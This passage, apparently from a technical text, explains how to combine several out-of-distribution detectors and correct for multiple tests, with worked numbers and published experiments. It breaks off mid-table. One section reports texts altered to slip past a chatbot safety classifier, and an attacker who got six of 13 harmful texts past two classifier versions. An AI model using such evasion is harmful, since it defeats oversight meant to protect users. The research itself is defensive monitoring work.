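Real channels usually lie between independence and duplication. Suppose two channels have standard normal scores on in-distribution inputs, and each raises an alarm when its score exceeds 1.645, which happens on 5 percent of those inputs. If the scores are also jointly normal, their correlation fully describes their dependence.

| Correlation | Any-channel rate | All-channel rate | Chance that one channel alarms if the other does |
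|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.75% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 3.2% | 64% |

The any-channel and all-channel false alarm rates in each row add up to 10 percent, the sum of the per-channel rates, because that sum counts each double alarm twice. Correlation therefore lowers the any-channel rate by the same amount that it raises the all-channel rate.

When channels are positively correlated, the any-channel rule adds fewer false alarms. At a correlation of 0.9, a second channel raises the false alarm rate from 5 to only 6.8 percent. Under the all-channel rule, a second channel cuts false alarms by a factor of 20 if it is independent of the first, but by only about a third if the correlation is 0.9.

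The consequences are worse if the designer has adjusted the thresholds assuming the channels are independent. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the any-channel rule uses a threshold of 1.95 and the all-channel rule uses 0.76. If the correlation is actually 0.9, the any-channel monitor rejects 3.6 percent of ordinary inputs and only loses some power. The all-channel monitor rejects 17 percent, more than three times the rate the designer allowed.

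The designer can estimate the false-alarm rate directly by running the complete monitor on a calibration set and counting the rejections. This works less well for very low rates. If 10,000 calibration images produce no joint alarm, the designer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03 percent, which is nearly 50 times the 1 in 160,000 that independence predicts for four channels. Similarly, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

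### A 2-of-4 rule with two related indicators

Martinez (2026), in *VSCOUT*, deals with this problem in a system that searches the past records of an industrial process for abnormal observations, so that the remaining records can serve as reference data. VSCOUT uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It computes four yes-or-no indicators:

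- whether the observation comes after the first lasting change in the record
- whether a group of standard outlier detectors flags it
- whether its compressed form lies unusually far from the average, by a measure called Hotelling's T²
- whether the autoencoder rebuilds it unusually badly.

VSCOUT labels an observation abnormal if at least two indicators fire. Two indicators can fire together in six ways, one for each pair. The false alarm rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the six joint probabilities, under any dependence. To get a usable formula, Martinez replaces each joint probability with the product of the two separate rates. If every indicator has the same rate a, this gives

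overall false alarm rate ≈ 6a².

An overall level of 5 percent then calls for a = √(0.05/6), or 9.1 percent per indicator.

Replacing joint probabilities with products assumes that the channels are independent, and Martinez warns that this doesn't strictly hold. An observation whose compressed form is far from the average is often also hard to rebuild, so T² and the rebuilding error tend to be high together. Martinez therefore treats the formula as a first approximation and checks the actual false alarm rate on data from the normal process.

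With all four indicators at 5 percent, the formula gives a total of 1.5 percent. A single correlated pair can nearly triple that. If T² and the rebuilding error fired together as often as the two channels above do at a correlation of 0.9, that pair alone would contribute 3.2 percent and the total would be about 4.4 percent.

On simulated data without outliers, VSCOUT flagged 4.2 percent of observations on average, and between 2.9 and 5.3 percent depending on the distribution. Martinez had set the false alarm rates of T² and the rebuilding error to 5 percent each. Not all of the difference from 1.5 percent can be attributed to correlation, because the group of outlier detectors follows its own any-channel rule and so probably has a false alarm rate well above 5 percent. The check on normal data is useful because it measures the combined effect of both problems.

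### Correlated misses

Correlation between channels on in-distribution inputs determines the false alarm rate. Under an any-channel rule, the benefit of an extra channel depends on how often it alarms on shifted inputs that the existing channels miss.

Suppose two channels each detect 60 percent of foggy images. If they are independent on foggy images, the any-channel rule detects 84 percent. If they miss exactly the same images, the rule detects 60 percent and the second channel adds nothing. If they never miss the same image, the rule detects all of them. Any of these cases can occur, whatever the correlation between the channels on clear images.

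For example, saturation and entropy may both fall on overcast days, so their false alarms coincide. Yet when a camera loses its colour, saturation can catch the fault while entropy misses it. Conversely, two networks may give unrelated scores on clear images but both miss thin smoke, because neither has learned a feature that responds to it. The calibration set cannot reveal this shared weakness because it contains no smoke.

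Two channels' misses can be correlated even when neither channel influences the other, because some shifted inputs are harder to detect. Suppose half the foggy images show light fog, of which each channel detects 30 percent, and half show dense fog, of which each detects 90 percent. Each channel then detects 60 percent overall. If the two are independent within each kind of fog, both miss 0.7² = 49 percent of the light-fog images and 0.1² = 1 percent of the dense-fog images, or 25 percent of all foggy images. If they were independent across all foggy images, both would miss only 0.4² = 16 percent. The correlation raises the all-channel rule's power from 36 to 45 percent, because the channels also detect more of the same images.

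### Shared blind spots

Channels can also share a *blind spot*, a kind of shift that they all tend to miss for the same reason. For example, if several detectors use the same layer of a network, a shift that leaves that layer's activations unchanged won't change any of their scores. Separate networks trained on the same data can have a milder version of this problem, because they may learn similar features and discard similar details.

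*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that many detectors share. In one experiment, a network learned to classify skin lesions from photographs without ink on the skin, and the detectors then had to flag photographs with ink marks. The distance-based Mahalanobis score detected red ink much better than black ink. Its AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution image gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, was 31.5 percent higher for red.

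Lesions are reddish, so the detector did better on marks that resembled the network's target. Across seven benchmarks, most of the 40 detection methods did significantly worse when the foreign object differed in colour from the region the network relied on. The team also recoloured some of the foreign objects to rule out other differences between the red and black examples.

Performance dropped more on average for methods that use a network's hidden layers than for those that use its output. Many hidden-layer methods give less weight to directions in which the training activations vary a lot, and the colour changes lay largely along such directions. A designer who combines several of these methods under an any-channel rule should expect the weakest results on the same kind of object, although lower averages don't prove that the methods miss the same images.

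Detectors that use different layers may be less correlated. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one kind of foreign object was the least effective for another.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic evidence on shared failures comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

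Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested extensively.

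Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post about the experiment, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs.

The discrepancy grows with the number of programs that fail on the same input. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect three or more to fail together on less than one of the million inputs. Three or more failed on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed.

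Writing the programs at separate locations didn't do much to prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs. A program from Irvine failed on only 936, but those included all 323.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. More than one program checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but not for one of 180 degrees. But shared mistakes didn't always cause many joint failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Each of the four failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but the mistake caused a joint failure on only eight inputs.

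Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested, and said that N-version programming might still work, though less well than it would if the versions failed independently. Their experiment is an imperfect model of a monitor because all 27 programs attempted the same calculation, whereas a designer can choose channels that measure different things, such as colour and sharpness. It more closely matches a monitor built from several networks trained on the same task.

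*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI systems. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. According to Shape of Code, at least two Pascal programs failed together on 426 inputs, and the figure was 424 each for Python and Rust. Nearly all the joint failures therefore occurred within every language, so changing the language did almost nothing to make programs fail on different inputs.

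Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, a reduction of about two thirds. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group average would have been about 0.3, so correlation made group failures hundreds of times more common.

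Ron and colleagues trace many joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common mistakes in their experiment came from a flaw in the specification, which an earlier project had already tested. Rewriting an unclear specification may therefore remove some common failures, but others come from the difficulty of the task itself. Hardware engineers worry about a related problem, *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several redundant parts.

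### Adding a second and third classifier

The preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measures what extra channels add to a text monitor. It studies safety classifiers, which score text sent to a chatbot for harmfulness. The test set was 49 deliberately altered texts that the main classifier scored as safe. Up to three auxiliary classifiers scored the same texts, and each raised an alarm if the gap between its score and the main classifier's was larger than on 95 percent of clean texts.

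The table gives the best result for each number of auxiliary classifiers under an any-channel rule. The last column is calculated rather than measured. It applies the limits that hold for any dependence between channels, assuming each channel's false alarm rate is exactly 5 percent.

| Auxiliary classifiers | Altered texts flagged | Possible overall false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 of 49 | 5% |
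| 2 | 48 of 49 | 5–10% |
| 3 | 48 of 49 | 5–15% |

Leong acknowledges not holding the combined false alarm rate fixed. The detection figures for two and three classifiers are therefore upper bounds on what those classifiers would achieve at a fixed overall rate. Stricter per-channel levels, such as those from a Bonferroni or Šidák correction, might eliminate some of the 48 detections.

The false alarms in this design are probably correlated because every channel compares its own score with the same main score, so an unusual main score on a clean text can set off several channels at once. This would keep the combined false-alarm rate below the upper end of the range, but measuring by how much requires counting false alarms on clean texts.

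The experiment can't show much about correlated misses either, because the best single classifier missed only three texts. Its partner in the best pair, Llama Guard, flagged 37 of the 49 texts, so if its misses were independent, it would catch two or three of those three, and it caught two. The third classifier missed the one remaining text. Leong also picked the best single classifier and the best pair after seeing the results on these same texts, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

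The best single classifier had the same architecture and size as the main classifier, and both had been trained on the same dataset. It still disagreed strongly with the main classifier on texts altered to mislead only the main classifier, although one might have expected the two to share blind spots. Leong found no clear advantage for auxiliary classifiers with a different architecture, but cautions that a comparison of four models can't rule one out.

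An attacker can also deliberately cause correlated misses. In a separate test, Leong gave a simulated attacker full access to two versions of one model. The attacker started with 13 texts that both versions scored as harmful and got six of them past both. Two channels that rarely miss the same accidental shift may therefore still fail together when someone targets both.

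## Correcting the any-channel rule for the number of channels

An any-channel monitor with eleven independent channels, each at a level of 5 percent, rejects 43 percent of ordinary inputs. To bring that down to 5 percent, the designer has to make every channel stricter. Several standard corrections do this, and they differ in what they assume about the dependence between channels and in how much power they lose.

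### The family-wise error rate

A family is a group of statistical tests judged together, and its *family-wise error rate* is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. In a monitor, the family consists of the n channels' tests on one input. Each channel's null hypothesis is that its score follows the usual in-distribution pattern.

If the input is in-distribution, all n null hypotheses are true, so every alarm is a mistake. The false alarm rate of the any-channel rule therefore equals the family-wise error rate, and any method that limits the family-wise error rate also limits false alarms.

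The false discovery rate across the channels also equals this value. For an in-distribution input, the share of alarms that are mistaken is 1 if any channel alarms and is defined as 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of at least one alarm. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*, use this equality to build a monitor from a procedure for controlling the false discovery rate. In most applications, controlling that rate is a weaker guarantee than controlling the family-wise error rate, but here the two guarantees are the same.

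The two rates differ when the input is out-of-distribution but only some channels have shifted. If the camera loses its colour, for example, an alarm from the brightness channel is still false because brightness hasn't shifted. This matters to an engineer who wants to know what broke, but it doesn't affect the decision to reject the image, which is correct either way.

### Bonferroni and Šidák levels

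The *Bonferroni correction* gives each of the n channels a level of α/n, where α is the overall level. The per-channel false-alarm rates then add up to α, so the any-channel rule's false-alarm rate can't exceed α, however the channels depend on one another. With four channels and an overall level of 5 percent, each channel gets 1.25 percent. The monitor rejects the hazy image with p-values of 0.20, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03, because the p-values for saturation and entropy are both below 0.0125. At an overall level of 1 percent, the per-channel level is 0.0025 and the monitor accepts the image.

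The shares don't have to be equal. A designer who worries most about colour faults could give saturation 3.5 percent and the other three channels 0.5 percent each. Any split that adds up to α keeps the guarantee, provided the designer chooses it before seeing the input.

The *Šidák correction* starts from the formula for independent channels. Setting 1 − (1 − a)^n equal to α and solving for the per-channel level a gives

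a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n).

For four channels and α = 0.05, this per-channel rate is 1.27 percent, slightly higher than Bonferroni's 1.25 percent. The overall false-alarm rate is exactly α if the channels are independent. It stays at or below α for some kinds of positive dependence, including jointly normal scores with no negative correlations. It can slightly exceed α if the channels alarm together less often than independent channels would. In the worst case, where no two channels ever alarm on the same input, the overall rate at α = 0.05 is at most 5.13 percent for any number of channels.

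The choice between the two corrections therefore hardly matters in practice. Strong positive correlation between channels matters far more, because neither correction adjusts for it. If eleven channels are in effect copies of one detector, the Bonferroni correction gives the monitor a false alarm rate of 0.45 percent when the designer was willing to accept 5 percent.

### The price of an extra channel

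Suppose the channels are independent, with standard normal scores, and a shift moves one of them by 3 standard deviations. The table shows how often an any-channel rule with Šidák levels detects the shift at an overall level of 5 percent. The last column shows the overall false alarm rate if the designer left every channel at 5 percent instead.

| Channels | Per-channel level | Threshold | Power | False alarms without correction |
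|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 91.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.27% | 2.23 | 78.7% | 18.5% |
| 11 | 0.47% | 2.60 | 67.1% | 43.1% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 3.28 | 41.9% | 99.4% |

Going from one channel to a hundred cuts the power against this shift by more than half. The threshold rises by only 1.64 standard deviations, so a shift of 5 standard deviations in one channel would still set off the hundred-channel monitor 96 percent of the time. Extra channels mainly reduce the monitor's sensitivity to moderate shifts.

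Adding channels lets a monitor detect more kinds of fault. Suppose there are four possible faults, each of which shifts a different channel by 3 standard deviations. A monitor with one channel detects its own fault 91.2 percent of the time and the other three at the false alarm rate of 5 percent, for an average of 26.6 percent. The four-channel monitor detects each fault 78.7 percent of the time. A channel that only reacts to faults the others already catch well still requires stricter thresholds on every channel, but it doesn't extend the monitor's coverage.

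The loss of power is also limited, as Magesh and colleagues point out for two channels. An any-channel rule with Bonferroni levels rejects everything that its best channel rejects at level α/n, so its power is never lower than that channel's at that level, even if the other channels are useless or move in the wrong direction.

### The Simes test

The Bonferroni rule uses only the smallest p-value. Suppose an image is slightly odd on every channel, with p-values of 0.03, 0.035, 0.04 and 0.045. None is below 0.0125, so the rule accepts the image, although four p-values this low would be unlikely for an in-distribution image if the channels were independent.

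The *Simes test*, which R. J. Simes published in 1986 as an improved Bonferroni procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each position its own threshold. It rejects the input if, for at least one i, the i-th smallest p-value is at or below

iα/n.

For four channels at α = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The three smallest p-values for the image above exceed their thresholds, but the largest, 0.045, is below 0.05, so the test rejects the image.

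The Simes test applies the k-of-n rules for every k from 1 to n at once. It rejects if at least one channel alarms at level α/n, or at least two at 2α/n, and so on up to all n at α. It rejects whenever Bonferroni does, because its first condition is the Bonferroni rule.

For independent channels with continuous scores, the Simes test has a false alarm rate of exactly α, even with its extra rejections. The rate also stays at or below α under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high p-value on one channel does not make high p-values on the others less likely. Jointly normal scores with no negative correlations meet this condition.

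Without such a condition the guarantee can fail. Each k-of-n rule inside the test has a false-alarm rate of at most α on its own under any dependence, because the per-channel rates add up to kα and a rejection takes at least k alarms. But the test rejects an input when any one of these rules does, so its overall rate can exceed α. With two channels and α = 0.05, suppose the p-values are never both below 0.025 on the same input, but whenever one falls between 0.025 and 0.05, so does the other. One channel then triggers the first threshold on 2.5 percent of ordinary inputs, the other does so on a different 2.5 percent, and both pass the second threshold on yet another 2.5 percent. The test therefore flags 7.5 percent of ordinary inputs. Real channels are unlikely to behave like this, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to rule it out.

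The Simes test is only modestly more powerful than Bonferroni. When four independent channels all move by 1.5 standard deviations, Bonferroni detects 64.7 percent of shifted inputs, the Simes test detects 67.8 percent, and a 2-of-4 rule tuned to the same false alarm rate detects 79.8 percent. Most of the false alarms that the Simes test allows come from its any-channel part, so it behaves like an any-channel rule that is slightly better at detecting shifts spread across channels.

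The 1995 *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* uses the same thresholds. It finds the largest i that passes and rejects the i null hypotheses with the smallest p-values, so it also identifies which channels flag the input. It rejects an input exactly when the Simes test does.

### A procedure for any dependence

Magesh and colleagues wanted a monitor whose false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how the channels are related. Their procedure for K channels has five steps.

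1. Compute all K scores for the new image and for every calibration image.
2. Turn each of the new image's scores into a conformal p-value, using its rank among the calibration scores of the same channel.
3. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Compare the i-th smallest with αi/(C(K)K), where C(K) = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K).
5. Reject the image if at least one p-value is at or below its threshold.

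These are the Simes thresholds divided by C(K). The harmonic sum in C(K) accounts for arbitrary dependence. The factor 1 + ε, where ε > 0, adds a margin in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance.

The harmonic sum comes from a 2001 counting argument by Benjamini and Yekutieli, which Magesh and colleagues adapt. Suppose the thresholds rise in steps of width s, so the i-th threshold is i × s. When the test raises a false alarm, let m be the largest position that passes, and assign 1/m of the alarm to each of the m channels with the lowest p-values. A channel whose p-value is between (j − 1)s and js can be in that group only if m is at least j, so it receives at most 1/j. An in-distribution p-value falls in any given step with probability s, so one channel receives at most s(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K) on average, and all K channels together receive at most K times that.

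The shares of each false alarm add up to one, so this total is an upper limit on the false alarm rate. With the Simes step of α/K, the limit is α times the harmonic sum. For two channels, the limit is 1.5α, which is exactly the 7.5 percent in the example above. Dividing the steps by the harmonic sum brings the limit back to α.

This protection makes it much harder for a single channel to trigger a rejection. For eleven channels the harmonic sum is 3.02. With ε = 1, which Magesh and colleagues call conservative, C(11) is 6.04, so the smallest p-value must be at or below about α/66 to trigger a rejection alone. The Bonferroni correction also tolerates any dependence, with a looser threshold of α/11.

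At α = 0.10, the procedure's first threshold is 0.0015 and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0091. An image with one p-value of 0.004 and ten ordinary ones sets off the Bonferroni monitor but not the procedure. The procedure can flag an image that the Bonferroni monitor misses only if at least seven channels have low p-values, because its seventh threshold, 0.0105, is the first to exceed 0.0091. For example, only the procedure would flag an image with all eleven p-values at 0.012, since its last threshold is 0.0166.

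That comparison puts the procedure at a slight disadvantage, because plain Bonferroni has no margin for an unlucky calibration set. Magesh and colleagues also define a Bonferroni version that includes the same factor 1 + ε, with a threshold of α/22. The procedure's threshold is higher than this when at least four channels are low, but it is still lower when a shift shows up in only one, two or three channels.

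### Detection rates for small photographs

Magesh and colleagues found that the Bonferroni version did worse in experiments, contrary to what one might expect from this arithmetic. They used two standard image classifiers, ResNet34 and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They computed eleven scores from ResNet34: five Mahalanobis, five Gram and one energy. A Gram score measures how far the correlations among a layer's features fall outside the range seen in training. The energy score is computed from the network's outputs.

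The table gives the share of foreign images that each method detected with ResNet34 at a false alarm rate of 10 percent. These images are house numbers from the SVHN dataset and pictures from three other collections.

| Method | SVHN | ImageNet | LSUN | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 73.2% | 76.8% | 81.2% | 80.1% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 96.0% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
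| At least half of the scores alarm | 81.1% | 86.5% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| Bonferroni version, 11 scores | 96.4% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Full procedure, 11 scores | 97.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% |

The fourth row is an agreement rule. Magesh and colleagues call it "naive averaging", but it rejects an image when at least six of the eleven scores exceed their thresholds. With the same scores and false alarm rate, its detection rate for foreign images was 6 to 15 points lower than that of the Bonferroni version. It also did worse than the summed Gram score alone. This fits the finding that different layers react to different datasets, so often fewer than six scores exceed their thresholds.

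With SVHN as the training data, the full procedure detected at least 99.8 percent of images from ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN on both networks. It detected fewer of the CIFAR-10 images, 97.4 percent on ResNet34 and 95.2 percent on DenseNet, while the majority rule detected 86.1 and 77.2 percent.

The DenseNet result also shows that extra channels can reduce detection. Its four Mahalanobis scores alone detected 97.6 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The four Gram scores alone detected only 72.8 percent, and adding them and the energy score to the Mahalanobis scores lowered detection to 95.2 percent. This was the only one of the 16 cases in which the all-score combination was more than one point below the best.

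Combining scores doesn't make up for a weak set of them, either. Ten scores from a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object, detected only 72.8 percent of house-number images.

### Theoretical thresholds or matched ones

Magesh and colleagues don't state how they set the cut-offs behind these tables. They probably adjusted each method until it rejected 10 percent of in-distribution images, because the tables report power at a false alarm rate of 10 percent for every method, including baselines that have no theoretical threshold. They also measured the false alarm rates that the theoretical thresholds produce in a separate experiment. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, these rates were well below the limit, so a method that used those thresholds in the tables would not have had a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

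If the rates were matched, the constant C(K) had no effect on the results, because dividing every threshold by six and then raising α until the false alarm rate reaches 10 percent gives the same thresholds again. In that case, the last two rows of the table compare the shapes of the Simes and smallest p-value rules without the stricter thresholds that the guarantee requires. The difference of about one point for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 is plausible for a change in shape alone. In the worst case for Bonferroni, DenseNet trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the difference reached 3.5 points.

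A designer who uses the theoretical thresholds should therefore expect a false-alarm rate below the stated level and less power to detect shifts than the tables show.

In the separate experiment, the false alarm rate for ResNet34 trained on SVHN was puzzlingly close to the theoretical limit. With independent or positively dependent channels, thresholds this strict should keep the rate to at most a third of that limit. Unusual dependence between channels could explain the gap, but so could the calibration set, which was 5,000 images from the training data. If the pre-trained network had learned from those images, it would score them as more typical than new ones, and new in-distribution images would raise too many alarms, which correcting for the number of channels does not prevent.

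### Calibrating the smallest p-value directly

The designer can measure how often the channels alarm together on the calibration images, so the correction doesn't have to assume either independence or the worst case. One way to use this information is to treat the smallest p-value as a single new score.

The designer splits the calibration images into two parts and uses the first to convert channel scores into p-values, as before. For each image in the second part, the designer computes all n p-values and keeps only the smallest. The monitor computes the smallest p-value for a new image in the same way, and rejects the image if that value ranks among the lowest 5 percent of those from the second part.

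The ranking argument for a single conformal p-value also applies to this new score, so the guarantee holds however the channels depend on each other. Correlated channels produce very small minima less often than independent ones, so the cut-off is automatically higher.

The saving can be large. Suppose there are eleven channels with normal scores, an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and a shift that moves one channel by 3 standard deviations. The figures for the two correlated cases are approximate.

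| Correlation between every pair | Per-channel level after direct calibration | Power of the shifted channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 82% |

The Bonferroni correction would set each channel's false alarm rate at 0.45 percent in all three cases, with a power of 65 percent. At a correlation of 0.9, the any-channel rule's actual false alarm rate would be about 1.5 percent.

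The same approach works for other combinations, including the Simes test and any k-of-n rule, because the ranking argument holds however the final score is computed. Magesh and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, by Haroush and others from 2021, which merges the readings from all layers of an image network into one score and computes an empirical p-value for it. They object that its guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, whereas their own holds with high probability for the particular set in use. This difference comes from the margin for the calibration set, which a designer can also add to a directly calibrated score.

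Direct calibration needs more data because it splits the calibration images. The designer also has to repeat it after adding or replacing a channel, whereas Bonferroni only requires recomputing α/n and calibrating the new channel. With enough in-distribution data, however, direct calibration is better than the harmonic correction in every case I can think of.

### Layers of one network and collections of networks

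Later experiments support the point about constants. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined detectors from different layers of a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10. Each detector measured the distance from an image's features to those of its 50th-nearest training image. At a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, the last layer alone missed 24.1 percent of out-of-distribution images on average. Combining the layers with the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds cut this to 10.7 percent, and adding the harmonic correction gave 10.6 percent. A near tie is expected because the two methods are the same rule at a matched false alarm rate. Fisher's method, which pools the p-values instead of counting alarms, did better than both.

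Adding more layers didn't always help. With a different network and the energy score, the last layer alone missed 34.1 percent of house numbers, while the Benjamini-Hochberg combination missed 45.6 percent. The earlier layers presumably did little to help detect house numbers but made the threshold for the last layer stricter.

Separate networks can also serve as channels. In *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection* (CVPR 2024), Xue, He and colleagues present ZODE, which runs an image through a collection of pre-trained networks, computes one p-value per network, and rejects the image if any p-value is at or below its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold. Their proof that the false alarm rate stays at or below α assumes that the networks' scores are independent. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail in practice, and they check the rate on data instead.

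With seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, ZODE missed an average of 3.8 percent of foreign images at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, while the best single network missed 11.0 percent.

The results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were more mixed. ZODE used six networks there and missed 24.1 percent of out-of-distribution images on average, against 27.0 percent for the best single network, DINOv2. ZODE did much better on images of textures, missing 3.2 percent against DINOv2's 35.7 percent, but worse on two collections of scenes, missing 41.7 and 49.4 percent against 29.8 and 38.5 percent. Adding the five weaker networks had made the threshold for DINOv2 stricter. Xue and colleagues also tuned a setting in most of the ImageNet detectors to minimise missed shifts, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

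They compared ZODE with four other ways of combining the six networks:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Any network, no correction | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| ZODE | 5.3% | 24.1% |
| At least 60% of networks | 4.6% | 29.8% |
| Average p-value | 1.9% | 44.4% |
| Harmonic correction | 1.8% | 42.2% |

Most of this table shows only that a rule with more false alarms misses fewer shifts. That doesn't make the uncorrected rule a better detector than ZODE or the harmonic correction a worse one. The harmonic correction is ZODE at a stricter level. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, was between 93.9 and 94.6 percent for all five.

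The comparison between ZODE and the 60 percent vote is more informative because their false alarm rates are close. With six networks, the vote is a 4-of-6 rule. It did almost as well as ZODE on the scenes but missed 19.3 percent of the textures, about six times as many as ZODE. Xue and colleagues show examples of texture images that only one network flagged, which the vote would accept.

The networks also tend to raise false alarms on the same images. If the six networks were independent, the uncorrected rule at 5 percent each would reject 26.5 percent of ordinary images, nearly twice the observed 14.2 percent. This dependence made ZODE statistically conservative, as the condition for the Simes test would suggest for positively related channels. ZODE needed a nominal α of 6.5 percent to reach an actual false alarm rate of 5.3 percent.

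### Many small tests on a batch

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that corrections can work surprisingly well even with thousands of tests, which is when corrections look most wasteful. They tested whether a batch of new images came from the same distribution as the training images. They applied shifts such as noise, rotations and missing classes to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

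One approach ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each dimension of the data, such as each pixel or classifier output. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A Bonferroni correction then combined the results, making this an any-channel rule with one channel per dimension. The alternative was a single joint test, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the batches in all dimensions at once using a measure of similarity between pairs of images.

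The table shows the share of shifts detected at a level of 5 percent, for raw pixels and for the best representation under each approach.

| Test and representation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% |
| Joint test, raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% |
| Separate tests, classifier outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% |
| Joint test, untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% |

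Rabanser and colleagues had not expected the separate tests to remain competitive after such a large correction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so for a test to detect a shift, its p-value had to be no higher than about 0.000016. This requirement put the separate tests at a serious disadvantage with ten images, but not with a thousand.

Batches make this possible because even a small shift can produce a tiny p-value when there are enough images. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in MNIST's own training and test sets, they found a p-value of 0.00000000027, far below the corrected threshold of about 0.00006. A monitor that tests one image at a time can't accumulate evidence across images, and its conformal p-values can't fall below 1/(1 + n) with n calibration images. Correcting for thousands of channels therefore hurts detection much more for single images than for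 batches.

The classifier outputs probably did best because they reduced thousands of dimensions to ten, which made the correction far milder, and kept the features that the classifier had learned to use. The joint test relied on one fixed kind of similarity measure, so other joint tests might do better than separate tests. Still, the comparison shows that choosing a few informative channels can matter more than choosing between separate and joint tests.

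## Pooling the evidence instead of counting alarms

The any-channel monitor in the four-channel example has a threshold of 2.23 standard deviations, so it accepts an image that scores 2.2 on every channel. If the channels are independent, only about one in-distribution image in 27 million would score that high on all four. The monitor accepts the image because it treats a score just below the threshold the same as an ordinary one.

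Counting also ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. The 2-of-4 rule, with its threshold of 1.30, accepts an image that scores 10 on one channel and 1.2 on the other three, because a score of ten standard deviations still counts as only one alarm.

A pooling rule adds up the evidence from all channels and compares the total with one threshold. Pooling rules differ mainly in how far a single extreme channel can move the total and how correlation between channels affects the false alarm rate.

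### Fisher's method and the summed z-score

*Fisher's method* multiplies the p-values together. Its usual form is

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ).

For an in-distribution input with n independent channels, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With four channels and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the monitor flags an input when X exceeds 15.51, which means the product of the four p-values is below 0.00043. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses X to merge several out-of-distribution detectors into one score.

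The *summed z-score*, or Stouffer's method, first turns each p-value into the standard normal score that would have produced it, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). It then computes

S = (z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₙ)/√n.

If the channels are independent, S is again standard normal on in-distribution inputs, so the threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate is 1.645. If one of four channels moves by 3, the average of S rises by 3/√4 = 1.5, and the rule detects Φ(1.5 − 1.645) = 44.2 percent of the shifted inputs. If all four move by 1.5, the average of S rises by 3 and the rule detects 91.2 percent.

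The table compares both methods with two counting rules at the same overall level. The figures for Fisher's method come from numerical integration.

| Rule | One channel by 3 | Two channels by 2.12 | Four channels by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
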